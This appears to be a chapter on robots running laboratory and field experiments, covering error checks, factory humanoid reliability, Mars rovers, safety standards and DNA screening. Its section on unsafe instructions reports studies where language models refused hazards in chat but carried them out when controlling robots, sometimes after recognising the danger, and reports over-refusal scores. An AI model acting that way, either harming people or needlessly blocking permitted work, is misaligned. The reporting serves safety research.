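A jammed plate is a visible failure that wastes time and perhaps a sample. An air bubble in a pipette tip, a missed tare or the wrong bottle can cause a silent failure, in which the experiment continues to a result that looks normal but is wrong.

Silent failures matter more as experiments get larger. If a robot tests twelve growth conditions in separate 50-step procedures, and each procedure has a 10% chance of a silent error, there is a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one result is wrong, possibly the one that looks best.

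Laboratories already use several checks against such errors, and a robot could carry them out too.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a container before and after filling it | Blocked tips, missed wells, spills | The right amount of the wrong liquid |
| Taking images | Missing tips, large bubbles, misplaced objects | Wrong concentrations, early contamination |
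| Running controls, which are samples with known expected results | Spoiled reagents, widespread contamination, faulty instruments | A mistake in one test sample |
| Preparing repeated samples | Random slips that affect one sample | Mistakes that all the samples share |

Weighing a plate before and after the robot fills it is a simple way to detect large pipetting errors. Putting 100 µl of water in each well of a 96-well plate should add 9.6 g. If the robot misses a column of eight wells, the plate will be 0.8 g too light, which any laboratory balance can detect. A single well that is 10 µl short changes the total by only 0.01 g, a difference that evaporation could easily cause.

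Repeated samples can catch that kind of slip. If three copies of a sample give 10.1, 9.9 and 6.2, something probably went wrong with the third. With only two copies, the robot could tell that they disagreed but not which one was wrong. But if the robot forgot to tare the balance when it made the stock solution, all three copies could give nearly the same wrong answer. To catch this, the robot would have to prepare the stock more than once, which takes extra time and material.

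The timing of a check also matters. Weighing or photographing a plate during the procedure raises *c* because the robot can still correct a mistake. Controls and repeated samples usually reveal a problem only at the final measurement, when the robot may have to repeat the whole experiment. They still keep false results out of the data, but only if someone interprets the measurements correctly, as the A-Lab's correction showed.

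### The BMW deployment

Factories provide the best long-run evidence on humanoids. The most thoroughly reported deployment took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot in the body shop was the Figure 02 (BMW Group, 2026). BMW had tested the same model there for several weeks in 2024, in a separate trial. The Figure 03 arrived only in mid-2026, for a different job in logistics.

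At BMW, Figure AI's F.02 robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture. According to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, they had to place parts to within 5 mm in two seconds. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two robots.

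Figure says the deployment lasted 11 months and BMW Group says ten, but the robots worked for only part of that time. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, which would fill at most 25 five-day weeks, and only if one robot worked at a time. This fits Figure's own mention of six months of daily running.

Figure had three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, with 37 for loading; correct placement of all three parts in over 99% of cycles; and no interventions during a shift. It hasn't published results for any of them. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. That average may include time spent waiting for the production line, so the robots may still have met the 84-second target.

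A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that met the 99% success target would still fail about four times. To also meet the target of no interventions, it would have to correct every failure itself. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it improve the design, which suggests that people had to step in.

Figure also reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no count. The forearm failed most often because it had to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space without overheating. For the Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board that relayed signals to the wrist motors, along with the cables that moved with the joint, and the motor controllers now communicate directly with the robot's main computer.

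### How long a robot must run without failing

Without a failure count, nobody outside the project can calculate the robots' mean time between failures, which is the total running time divided by the number of failures. If failures occur at random at a steady rate and the mean time between them is *M*, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is

*R*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*M*)

To have a 90% chance of completing an eight-day experiment like the one at Liverpool, a robot working around the clock would need an *M* of about 1,800 hours. The robots at BMW ran for a total of only 1,250 hours. Even if they had never broken down, that would show with 95% confidence only that *M* was above about 420 hours. A robot with an *M* of 420 hours would have a 63% chance of lasting eight days.

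The same formula applies to interventions. A robot must average about 114 hours between interventions to have a 90% chance of getting through a 12-hour overnight run without one. This is a more realistic early goal for a laboratory humanoid, and it would already be useful.

### Newer deployments

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes Leju's Kuavo humanoids loading parts at ZhaoFeng, a wheel-bearing maker in China. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) covers a Xiaomi humanoid that loads nuts in a car factory. In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its own endurance test, in which Figure 03 robots sorted packages. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) reports the company's totals.

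| Robot and job | Running time | Output | Time per cycle | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, sheet metal | Over 1,250 h | Over 90,000 parts | 84 s required | Not published |
| Kuavo, bearing parts | About 1,000 h | Over 60,000 parts | 35–40 s; 15 s for a skilled person | Over 98% |
| Xiaomi, nuts | 3 h in March; July figure not published | Not published | 76 s required in March | 90.2% in March, 98% in July; about 99% for people |
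| Figure 03, packages | 200 h | About 249,560 packages | About 2.9 s on average | Not published |

None of these accounts gives the number of interventions. City News Service reports that the Kuavo's mean time between failures meets the required standard, but not what the standard is.

The Kuavo's 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15 robots. If each robot had run for 1,000 hours, it would have handled an average of only four parts an hour, far below the stated speed. A combined total of 1,000 hours would be about 67 hours per robot in a year. That is a short test of durability, though handling 60,000 parts is a substantial test of the task.

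Several robots also took turns during Figure's 200-hour test. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that one could leave for maintenance while another took over. The software could also trigger a reset when a robot got stuck. These are useful forms of recovery, but with them the test doesn't show how long one Figure 03 can run.

Figure reported no failure in the first eight hours, but this seems to refer to the operation as a whole. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) describes boxes that fell and stayed on the floor because the robot couldn't recover them. According to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, the test ran in Figure's own building, where a conveyor brought the same packages round again. A dropped package didn't stop the next one from arriving, but in a lab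 protocol one lost tube can make the remaining steps pointless. A replacement robot would also need a record of exactly which wells the previous robot had filled.

The Figure 03's current job at BMW is more varied. According to Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), it takes unsorted parts from large containers, places them in the right slots of a trolley and pulls the trolley. A BMW spokesperson said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that BMW is still validating the application. Neither BMW nor Figure AI has published a success rate for this work.

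### Why a factory record says little about a protocol

Repetition lets engineers find and remove the causes of failure one at a time. The Kuavos at ZhaoFeng needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold parts steadily. Purpose-built machines have taken this process further. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes (*Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). UA.News' *BMW completes one million driverless vehicle moves at factories* reports that BMW's system for moving unfinished cars without drivers is available more than 99.5% of the time, so it loses at most about seven minutes a day.

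Reliability at one task doesn't fully carry over to the next. When Xiaomi's robot reached 98% success with nuts, it had also begun sorting console panels and folding empty containers, but it succeeded at each of these only 90% of the time. At 90% per step, a robot would complete a 50-step protocol about once in 200 runs if it couldn't recover from errors. Even if 49 of the steps were 99.9% reliable, a single step at 50% would make the protocol fail more than half the time.

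A factory can also test its one task thoroughly. To show with 95% confidence that a step succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, a robot must complete it about 1,500 times in a row. At BMW's required speed, that takes three and a half shifts. Testing a protocol with 50 different steps to the same standard would take 75,000 attempts, or 1,250 hours at one a minute. Few research groups could justify this for a protocol they might use only twice, so a laboratory humanoid will have to rely much more on noticing and correcting its mistakes.

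## Experiments outside the laboratory

Outdoors, a robot may notice a mistake but be unable to correct it, because it can't repeat the run under the same conditions. Taking a soil core leaves a hole, and if the robot takes another core nearby a week later, rain may have changed the ground.

Robots in the field also lack much of the support that laboratory robots depend on. Wheels slip and feet sink, so a robot may not end up where it was meant to go. Sunlight changes by the hour, power runs short, and a technician may be days away. The rover Perseverance, which has worked on Mars since 2021, normally gets new commands only once per Martian day. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one drive, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing the sun, and its software couldn't find any usable rocks in the picture.

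### Comparing the soil in two fields

Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether a meadow stores more carbon in its soil than the ploughed field next to it. The first job, design, includes choosing how many cores to take. If the carbon content varies from spot to spot with a standard deviation of *s*, and a robot takes *n* cores from each field, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

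SE = *s*√(2/*n*)

With an *s* of 0.5 percentage points and 12 cores per field, the standard error is 0.2 points, so a real difference of 0.4 would barely be detectable. The formula also assumes that the cores are independent. Cores from neighbouring spots tend to be similar, so a robot that stays near the gate to save its battery gets a less precise estimate than the formula implies.

To sample soil for carbon measurement, the robot first has to translate the study design into a route, a coring depth and a rule for what to do if it finds rock at the chosen spot. It then clears the grass, presses a hollow tube into the ground, pulls it out, cuts the core to length, and bags and labels it. It also has to check that the core is complete and confirm where it came from. Upkeep includes wiping the tube so that meadow soil doesn't get into the other samples, recharging, and taking the bags to a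 laboratory that can measure the carbon.

If the robot carries a sensor that gives a rough reading on the spot, it can change the plan as it goes. Scientists call this adaptive sampling. It can use the same scoring rule as a self-driving laboratory, with a penalty for travel:

*a*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*) − *λd*(*x*)

Here *d* is the distance to spot *x*, and *λ* is the penalty per metre. Suppose one spot scores 13 before the penalty but is 800 metres away, while another scores 12 and is 100 metres away. With a penalty of 0.2 per 100 metres, the totals are 11.4 and 11.8, so the robot goes to the nearer one.

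Adaptive sampling finds unusual places quickly, but it can bias a comparison. A robot that keeps returning to the richest parts of the meadow will collect cores whose average is too high. The ecologist would also need some randomly placed cores, or a statistical model that accounts for how the robot chose its sampling sites.

### Rovers that choose their own rocks

Mars rovers have the longest record of this kind of work. Scientists can't pick a rock at the end of a drive until they have seen pictures from there, so rovers used to spend hours of daylight without a target. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote a program called AEGIS that lets a rover choose targets itself during that time.

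1. The rover takes a picture, and AEGIS looks for edges that form the outlines of rocks.
2. AEGIS measures each rock's size, brightness, shape and distance.
3. It rejects targets that would point the instrument too near the sun or at the rover itself, then ranks the rest by criteria that scientists have set.
4. The rover fires a laser at the winner and analyses the light from the vaporised rock to identify its elements.

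In its first year of routine use on the older rover Curiosity, AEGIS hit the preferred kind of material more than 93% of the time, according to JPL. Aiming blindly would have hit it about 24% of the time. Francis and colleagues counted 112 targets for Perseverance's laser over 83 Martian days. AEGIS chose half of them and people chose the other half. People also chose the instrument settings and where to point the camera.

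These are the developers' own figures, and blind aiming is an easy method to beat. The comparison doesn't show how often a geologist would have picked a better rock. AEGIS's usual settings also favour pale bedrock, so its targets, like the ecologist's richest soil cores, aren't a random sample. But some have been scientifically important. At one, Perseverance's laser instrument made its first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in the crater.

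Perseverance also adjusts its own schedule. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy. The software arrived in late 2023 and has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

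### Who plans the drives

Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that Perseverance has driven itself for about 90% of its total distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. People choose the destination and mark areas it must stay inside or avoid, and the rover finds a path around the rocks. It drives slowly. Its longest drive in a day covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), while a person could walk that distance in five minutes.

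The rover used to stop early on some drives because its position was too uncertain. It estimates its position from camera images, and on long drives the errors can add up to 35 metres. Since February 2026 it has been able to match a panorama to a map made from orbit, which takes about two minutes and gives its position to within 25 cm, according to NASA. The method found the right position for all 264 earlier stops that engineers tested. It runs on a commercial processor with some damaged memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and checks that the answers match.

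General-purpose AI models have begun to help plan routes for Mars rovers. In December 2025, JPL engineers gave Anthropic's Claude models the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then wrote a series of waypoints, the points where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance then drove two routes planned this way, covering 210 metres on one and 246 metres on the other, NASA reports.

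People changed the routes, although NASA describes them as made without human route planners. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the human drivers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, using ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't seen. The company calls the changes minor and says the engineers expect the method to halve planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would make a dangerous mistake. Verma (2026) writes in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team is still exploring generative models for planning longer routes.

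This work is closer to the design and translation jobs than to controlling a robot directly. Claude ran on Earth, where a slow answer did no harm, and the rover's own software steered it.

People still do most of the scientific comparison. Perseverance collected three rock samples from the inner edge of its crater, and its team hopes to collect more in the next region and compare how water altered the mineral olivine in each, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). The rover can measure rocks and seal samples in tubes, but the most detailed tests would require bringing the tubes to Earth.

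### Underwater vehicles and crop robots

Radio signals fade quickly in seawater, so an underwater vehicle must make many decisions alone. In 2018, researchers at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California sent one into a large eddy in the North Pacific to study plankton in the deep layer where chlorophyll is most concentrated. The vehicle found the layer and measured its temperature, then followed water of that temperature up and down while drifting with the current. It tracked and sampled the layer for four days without surfacing.

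People had chosen the eddy, the layer and the rule for following it. The vehicle decided only where to be at each moment, which was the hard part because the layer moves and nobody on a ship could see it. A built-in sampler collected the water, so the vehicle needed no hands. A humanoid would be useless here, except perhaps for loading the sampler on deck.

Crop robots usually have a simpler job. Plant breeders grow many varieties side by side and have to measure them all, often several times in a season. Small wheeled robots can drive between the rows and take pictures, which software uses to count plants or estimate stem width. People choose the varieties, the plot layout and the measurements, while the robot steers itself. Steering is difficult under the leaves, where satellite positioning is unreliable and every row looks much the same.

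In 2021, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that a camera-guided robot averaged 485 metres between human interventions in more than 25 km of field tests. At that rate, surveying 100 rows of 100 metres would require about 21 interventions, which is acceptable only when someone is working nearby. Newer machines may do better.

### Humanoids on tracks and mountains

Humanoids have recently become very good runners. Prasain (2026) reports in *के रोबोटले सगरमाथा आरोहण गर्ला ?* that in April 2026 a robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. In August, another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58.

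Walia (2026) argues in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that the mechanical problems of humanoids, including balance on two legs, are now largely solved. The sprint is good evidence that motors and balance software can handle hard, fast footfalls, though some robots at the same games fell. However, a running track is flat and firm, so the sprint doesn't show whether a robot can stop on loose stones and fill a bottle, as fieldwork may require.

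The best-known field trial of 2026 was less impressive. In June, the conservation group Geologic Dome announced that it had taken a modified Unitree G1 called Pemba to the top of Chimborazo, a volcano in Ecuador more than 6,000 metres high. The trek took 16 hours. According to *Humanoid Robot Preparing to Climb Mount Everest* (Wilkins, 2026), the robot walked on slopes of less than 30 degrees, and people carried it up the rest. A mountain guide on the trip told the news agency EFE that the robot walks well on slopes of up to 35 degrees, but that the team carried it for 80% of the ascent (*Un robot humanoide apunta a hacer historia al escalar el Monte Everest*, La Opinión, 2026).

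The robot Pemba wore special boots and a heated jacket, and it fell several times. Hours before the climb it was staggering, until specialists removed a small plastic part that had been left in after transport. Without their help, it might not have walked at all. The published accounts don't give its running time on the mountain, but a standard G1 runs for about two hours, so Pemba would have needed at least eight batteries to walk the whole way, even without the cold's effect on them.

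On Chimborazo, the robot's sensors recorded temperature and air pressure, and preliminary analysis suggests that its laser scanner worked well despite the snow, which could help researchers monitor glaciers. But carrying the same sensors in a rucksack would have been much easier than carrying a 35 kg robot. Neither account describes the robot collecting a sample or choosing where to measure, so the trip was a useful test of equipment in the cold, but not yet a field experiment by a humanoid.

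Geologic Dome hopes to take the robot to Mauna Kea in Hawaii and then to Everest. Nepal's lack of rules for robots has delayed the Everest attempt. People would carry the robot in pieces and reassemble it between base camp and Camp IV, at almost 8,000 metres. There it would help pick up small litter and record environmental data. Picking up litter would be the more informative test, because the robot would have to find an object, reach it on uneven ground and grip it in the cold.

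### Where legs and hands would help

Legs could let a robot work on steeper slopes, but it might fall. To stand on a slope of angle *θ* without slipping, a robot needs a coefficient of friction of at least tan *θ*, which is 0.45 at 24 degrees and 0.70 at 35. Perseverance's current tilt limit is 24 degrees, which Verma says the team set after thousands of simulations. Pemba can apparently manage steeper ground, but people were there to pick it up. A rover's drivers have to be more careful because a single mistake can end the mission. Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and was never freed.

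Taking the soil core would also be hard for a light humanoid. A 35 kg robot weighs about 343 newtons. If it presses a coring tube down with 250 newtons, the tube pushes back with the same force, leaving only 93 newtons on its feet, so they could easily slip. It could use a hammer instead, as people often do, but it would then have to keep its balance through each blow.

| Field job | Body that would probably suit it best | Main reason |
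|---|---|---|
| Measuring thousands of crop plants | Small wheeled robot | Cheap, stable and efficient over long distances |
| Mapping a glacier or cliff | Drone | Covers a wide area without touching the ground |
| Taking deep cores from soft soil | Heavy tracked vehicle | Presses hard without sinking or tipping |
| Turning over stones on a steep slope | Four-legged robot with an arm | Steps over rocks and falls less easily than a biped |
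| Repairing a weather station | Humanoid with good hands | Can use the ladders, latches and tools already there |

The last job may be the best early use for a humanoid outdoors. Much field station work involves similar chores, such as changing filters, clearing snow off sensors and replacing batteries. Bai and colleagues have proposed using their self-building laboratories at remote sites, and a humanoid could in principle keep one supplied. Wheeled robots and drones could bring back the samples, so the humanoid could work indoors on a flat floor for most of the day.

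## Safety rules, materials and permission

A humanoid looking after a remote field station would still need people to send it filters, batteries and sample bottles. Likewise, a laboratory robot that could carry out every step of a cell culture experiment would need someone to supply cells and growth factor and collect the waste. Cell banks usually supply only institutions that have signed an agreement, and a biosafety committee may have to approve the work. In Britain, anyone who carries out a regulated procedure on a living animal needs a personal licence, which a robot can't hold.

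A working body is therefore not enough for an AI system to run experiments. It also isn't required, since GPT-5 directed tens of thousands of reactions at Ginkgo without one.

### Four routes to a physical experiment

An AI system can run physical experiments through its own robot, an automated laboratory that sells remote access, a contract laboratory whose scientists do the work, or people who follow its instructions. These routes differ in who could refuse a request.

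| Route | Who orders materials | Who approves the work | Who can stop it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own robot | The owner, or the AI through the owner's account | The owner and any safety committee | The owner, or anyone near the stop button | Usually the owner; the maker if the robot was defective |
| Remote laboratory | Mostly the laboratory | Checking software and laboratory staff | Laboratory staff; the customer can cancel | The laboratory and the customer, depending on their contract |
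| Contract laboratory | Its scientists | The scientists and managers who accept the job | The scientists | The laboratory and the customer, depending on their contract |
| People following instructions | The people, or whoever pays them | Their employer, if they have one | Each person, at any step | The people and whoever directs them |

The last column is only a rough guide because liability varies between countries. But AI systems can't be sued or fined, so a person or an organisation is always responsible. China may soon specify how to divide that responsibility. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* describes a December 2026 proposal that would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators of humanoids, and give every robot a tamper-proof identifier.

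Contract laboratories are slow but probably provide the best scrutiny, because a trained scientist reads the request and may notice that it is dangerous or makes no sense. A remote laboratory is faster, but when software sends it hundreds of recipes a day, nobody can read each one carefully. People following instructions can use any instrument, though each may see only a small part of the work. An AI with its own robot and materials on hand could start an experiment without any outsider reviewing it, so more depends on the safeguards around the robot.

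From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need licences to ship certain legged robots, joints and software abroad. This could delay purchases by research groups elsewhere, since many of the cheaper humanoids come from China.

### Why a balancing robot can't just switch off

An ordinary robot arm has a simple emergency stop: cut the power, and brakes hold the joints still. A standing humanoid falls over.

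It also falls quickly. In the simplest model, the robot is a rigid body that pivots at its feet, with all its mass at height *h*. If it is leaning by a small angle *θ*₀ when the power fails, its lean after *t* seconds is

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/√(*h*/*g*))

A humanoid that stops balancing falls on a timescale of √(*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is gravitational acceleration. For an *h* of 0.9 metres, that is 0.30 seconds, and a lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. Anyone standing beside Agility's next humanoid, the 129 kg Digit 5, would therefore have less than a second to get clear if it fell.

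Agility delays the power cut so that its robot can stop without falling. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes a "category 1" stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest. This works when the danger is outside the robot, such as a person walking into its path. It helps little if the battery, a motor or the balance software has failed, because the robot needs all of these to stop safely. A laboratory robot might also spill an open bottle it is holding when somebody presses the stop button.

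### What the standards cover

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. BSI, the British standards body, says the main international standards do not cover balancing robots used in industry.

| Standard | What it covers | Gap for a laboratory humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the systems built around them | Doesn't address the risks of moving around |
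| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that balance actively |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Doesn't address industrial workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Still a draft; excludes many laboratory hazards |

ISO, the international standards organisation, lists the last of these as a committee draft, which means national members are still commenting on it. ISO's member countries will vote on it later. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said this is fast for a standard. The experts chose to cover robots of any shape that fall over when they lose power, partly because the industry couldn't agree on what counts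 as a humanoid.

The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that keeps the public out or restricts their access. Many research laboratories seem to fit that definition. However, the draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. It also doesn't cover hazards from corrosive or explosive surroundings, freezers, special hygiene requirements, or loads such as acids and bases. Even after the standard is published, laboratories will have to make their own assessment of the risk of a humanoid carrying a bottle of acid.

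### Working beside people

Robot arms can already work near people without a fence if there are suitable limits on their speed, their force or how close they come to people. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that the American version of ISO 10218 now includes the international guidance on such collaborative robots. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the standard allows sensors and scanners as well as physical barriers for protection, and treats cybersecurity as part of safety.

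Humanoids are further behind. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers, but Agility built Digit 5 to work without them. When a person comes near, Digit 5 can move away, wait or sit down. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers these responses, and the first customers should get access in the first half of 2027. Legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels, according to the Claims Journal article.

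The lack of a published standard doesn't amount to a ban. Standards are voluntary, though Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. An employer could decide after its own risk assessment that a small humanoid may share a room with trained staff. For a full-sized one, the distances are awkward. A robot that stops when someone approaches has to react at a distance of at least

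*d* = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the robot takes to notice the person, *t*ₛ the time it then takes to stop, and *d*ₛ the distance it travels while stopping. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, times of 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.2 metres, *d* is 1.9 metres. If the robot might also fall towards the person, adding its height of 1.8 metres brings the total to 3.7 metres. A robot that had to stop whenever someone came that close would spend much of the day standing still in a laboratory with narrow aisles. For the next few years, a large humanoid will probably get more done in a room of its own or at night.

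### Robots that carry out unsafe instructions

A robot that keeps its balance and avoids colliding with people can still do something dangerous because someone asked it to. General-purpose models often refuse such requests in conversation. In the autumn of 2026, several groups tested whether the same models refuse when they control a robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five unsafe instructions, most of which sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. Six of them then controlled a real two-armed robot by choosing gripper positions, and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of the six also controlled it by choosing joint angles, and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

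Some models misidentified the object. Others identified it correctly but did not predict what would happen to it, or recognized what the action would do and proceeded anyway. Models also rarely refused after the robot had started (12 of 214 refusals), which is a bad sign for laboratory work, where a hazard may appear halfway through a procedure.

The robots refused 18% of the time, but they didn't always cause harm in the other 82%, because they often failed at the movements. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, found that GPT-6 Astra attempted all 15 hazardous household tasks with a small arm but completed only four. Clumsiness is a poor safeguard because robots will complete more of these tasks as their movements improve.

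*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on simulated laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction was harmless but something in the scene made it unsafe to follow. For example, a person asks the robot to put away whatever needs to stay cold, and one item is a *Salmonella* culture that doesn't belong in the reagent fridge. Unsafe actions rose from 14% of cases in conversation to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models had identified the hazard before acting. In another task, the robot had just knocked over a bacterial culture and was told to put a tube standing in the spill back in its rack. It should have stopped and told someone, but it moved the tube in 39 of 40 simulated runs.

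The overall increase came entirely from the three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while two GPT models stayed at or below 10% and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no clear trend. This seems to conflict with the other two studies. In the real-robot trials by Sun and colleagues, Astra sometimes refused, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and Astra refused none of Grover's hazardous tasks. One possible reason is that the robot in SayDo had a command for speaking to its operator, while in Grover's test the only way to decline was a command meant for unachievable goals. The studies show that a model's answers in conversation are a poor guide to what it will do with a robot, but they don't settle how safe any particular model is, because the tasks and some of the models also differed.

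Training models to refuse more often can also stop them from doing harmless work. In SayDo, the safest models sometimes failed to complete harmless versions of the tasks. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), another benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 has a harm score of zero in both formats, but scores of 49.2 and 42.1 under the heading "over," which presumably measures unnecessary caution. A laboratory robot that stops unnecessarily overnight needs a person to restart it.

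Grover found that it helped to have the control software show Astra the same camera images before the first movement and ask whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous tasks, and it flagged none of 15 harmless ones. With so few trials, the true share of hazards it catches could be as low as about 82%. The check also relies on the model it is supposed to supervise, so if Astra mistakes one bottle for another, it will probably make the same mistake when answering. Laboratories therefore need some limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

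### Safeguards around the model

The first safeguard is simulation. In the self-building laboratory, Bai and colleagues had AI agents invent dangerous situations in the digital twin and turn the findings into candidate safety rules for later plans. A twin is good for detecting that an arm will hit a door, but it won't reveal a mislabelled bottle unless someone has thought to simulate one.

Limits on speed and force protect against mistakes that simulation misses. An arm's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so slowing it from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts the energy of a collision by a factor of 16. The laboratory's software caps the robot's speed, and a force sensor triggers a stop when the arm touches something unexpected. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes test software with a similar guard, which trims any command that exceeds the arm's operating limits before the arm receives it. The guard applies the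 same limits whatever the model's goal, but it doesn't check the chemistry, so a slow arm can still pour the wrong liquid.

Wang and colleagues gave LabEvolver, the system that learned to pour accurately, a gate that checks whether each command is properly formed, makes sense at that point in the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, the arm may not pick up the pH meter while still holding a test tube. When the gate blocks an action, it records the reason so that the agent can plan again. With lessons saved from earlier runs, the agent triggered the gate 60% less often during pH adjustment.

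Bai and colleagues required human approval before the robots started. Approving a whole plan is much more practical than approving each command. Reviewing the 236 liquid-handling commands in their quantum-dot experiment at 30 seconds each would have taken about two hours, and a tired reviewer might have approved the last hundred without reading them. It makes more sense to require a second approval only for changes to the plan and for steps that the robot can't undo.

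Somebody must also be able to stop the work. The self-building laboratory has a separate control for this, so an operator can stop the work without the agent's cooperation. What should happen after a stop depends on the experiment. A heater should usually switch off, but the ventilation should stay on, and someone needs to rescue any cells left in trypsin. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that keeps monitoring the experiment during long waits, when a reaction may overheat while no robot is moving. If a measurement is late or out of date, the software would block further actions or follow a shutdown procedure written in advance. The team has not yet validated the software's safety on real hardware.

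The same proposal includes a record of every action the model suggests, every decision by the safety software, every command sent and every reply from a device. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the model made a bad suggestion, the safety software let it through, or a machine failed to carry out a command. Three different companies may be responsible for these errors. The software also has to record the differences between the devices' clocks. Otherwise, if a balance's clock runs two seconds fast, a spill can appear in the log before the pour that caused it.

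### Screening DNA orders and customers

Safeguards on a robot can't control which materials reach it. Synthetic DNA gets the most attention because companies make it to order, and a few sequences could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Many suppliers voluntarily compare orders with databases of such sequences and check who the customer is.

The United States tried to make screening a condition of research funding. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with government grants were to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, verify that customers for worrying genetic sequences have a legitimate use, and report suspicious requests. The framework initially covered sequences of 200 letters or more, and the threshold was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025, the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline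 passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

The American framework covers companies that make DNA and those that sell benchtop machines for making it. Running experiments for remote customers doesn't by itself bring a laboratory under the framework, although the laboratory must still follow other laws, including those on dangerous pathogens. When such a laboratory orders DNA for a customer, the supplier may see only the laboratory's name. Screening customers is harder when an AI agent makes the requests, because checking the account holder once reveals little about what the agent will request a month later.

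The case for compulsory screening of DNA orders is that careful suppliers currently pay for checks that careless competitors can skip, and a customer with bad intentions only needs to find one careless supplier. Remote laboratories could add a useful second check because they see the whole protocol, rather than just the DNA sequence, and can judge whether the steps make sense together.

Stricter rules would also slow down much harmless research. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of which are dangerous. If its software catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff have to examine about 1,009 orders. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, they would have to examine about 109. Each false alarm can delay an experiment for days, and customer checks tend to be hardest on new companies and on researchers at little-known institutions. Some customers would also object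 to telling a remote laboratory the purpose of confidential work.

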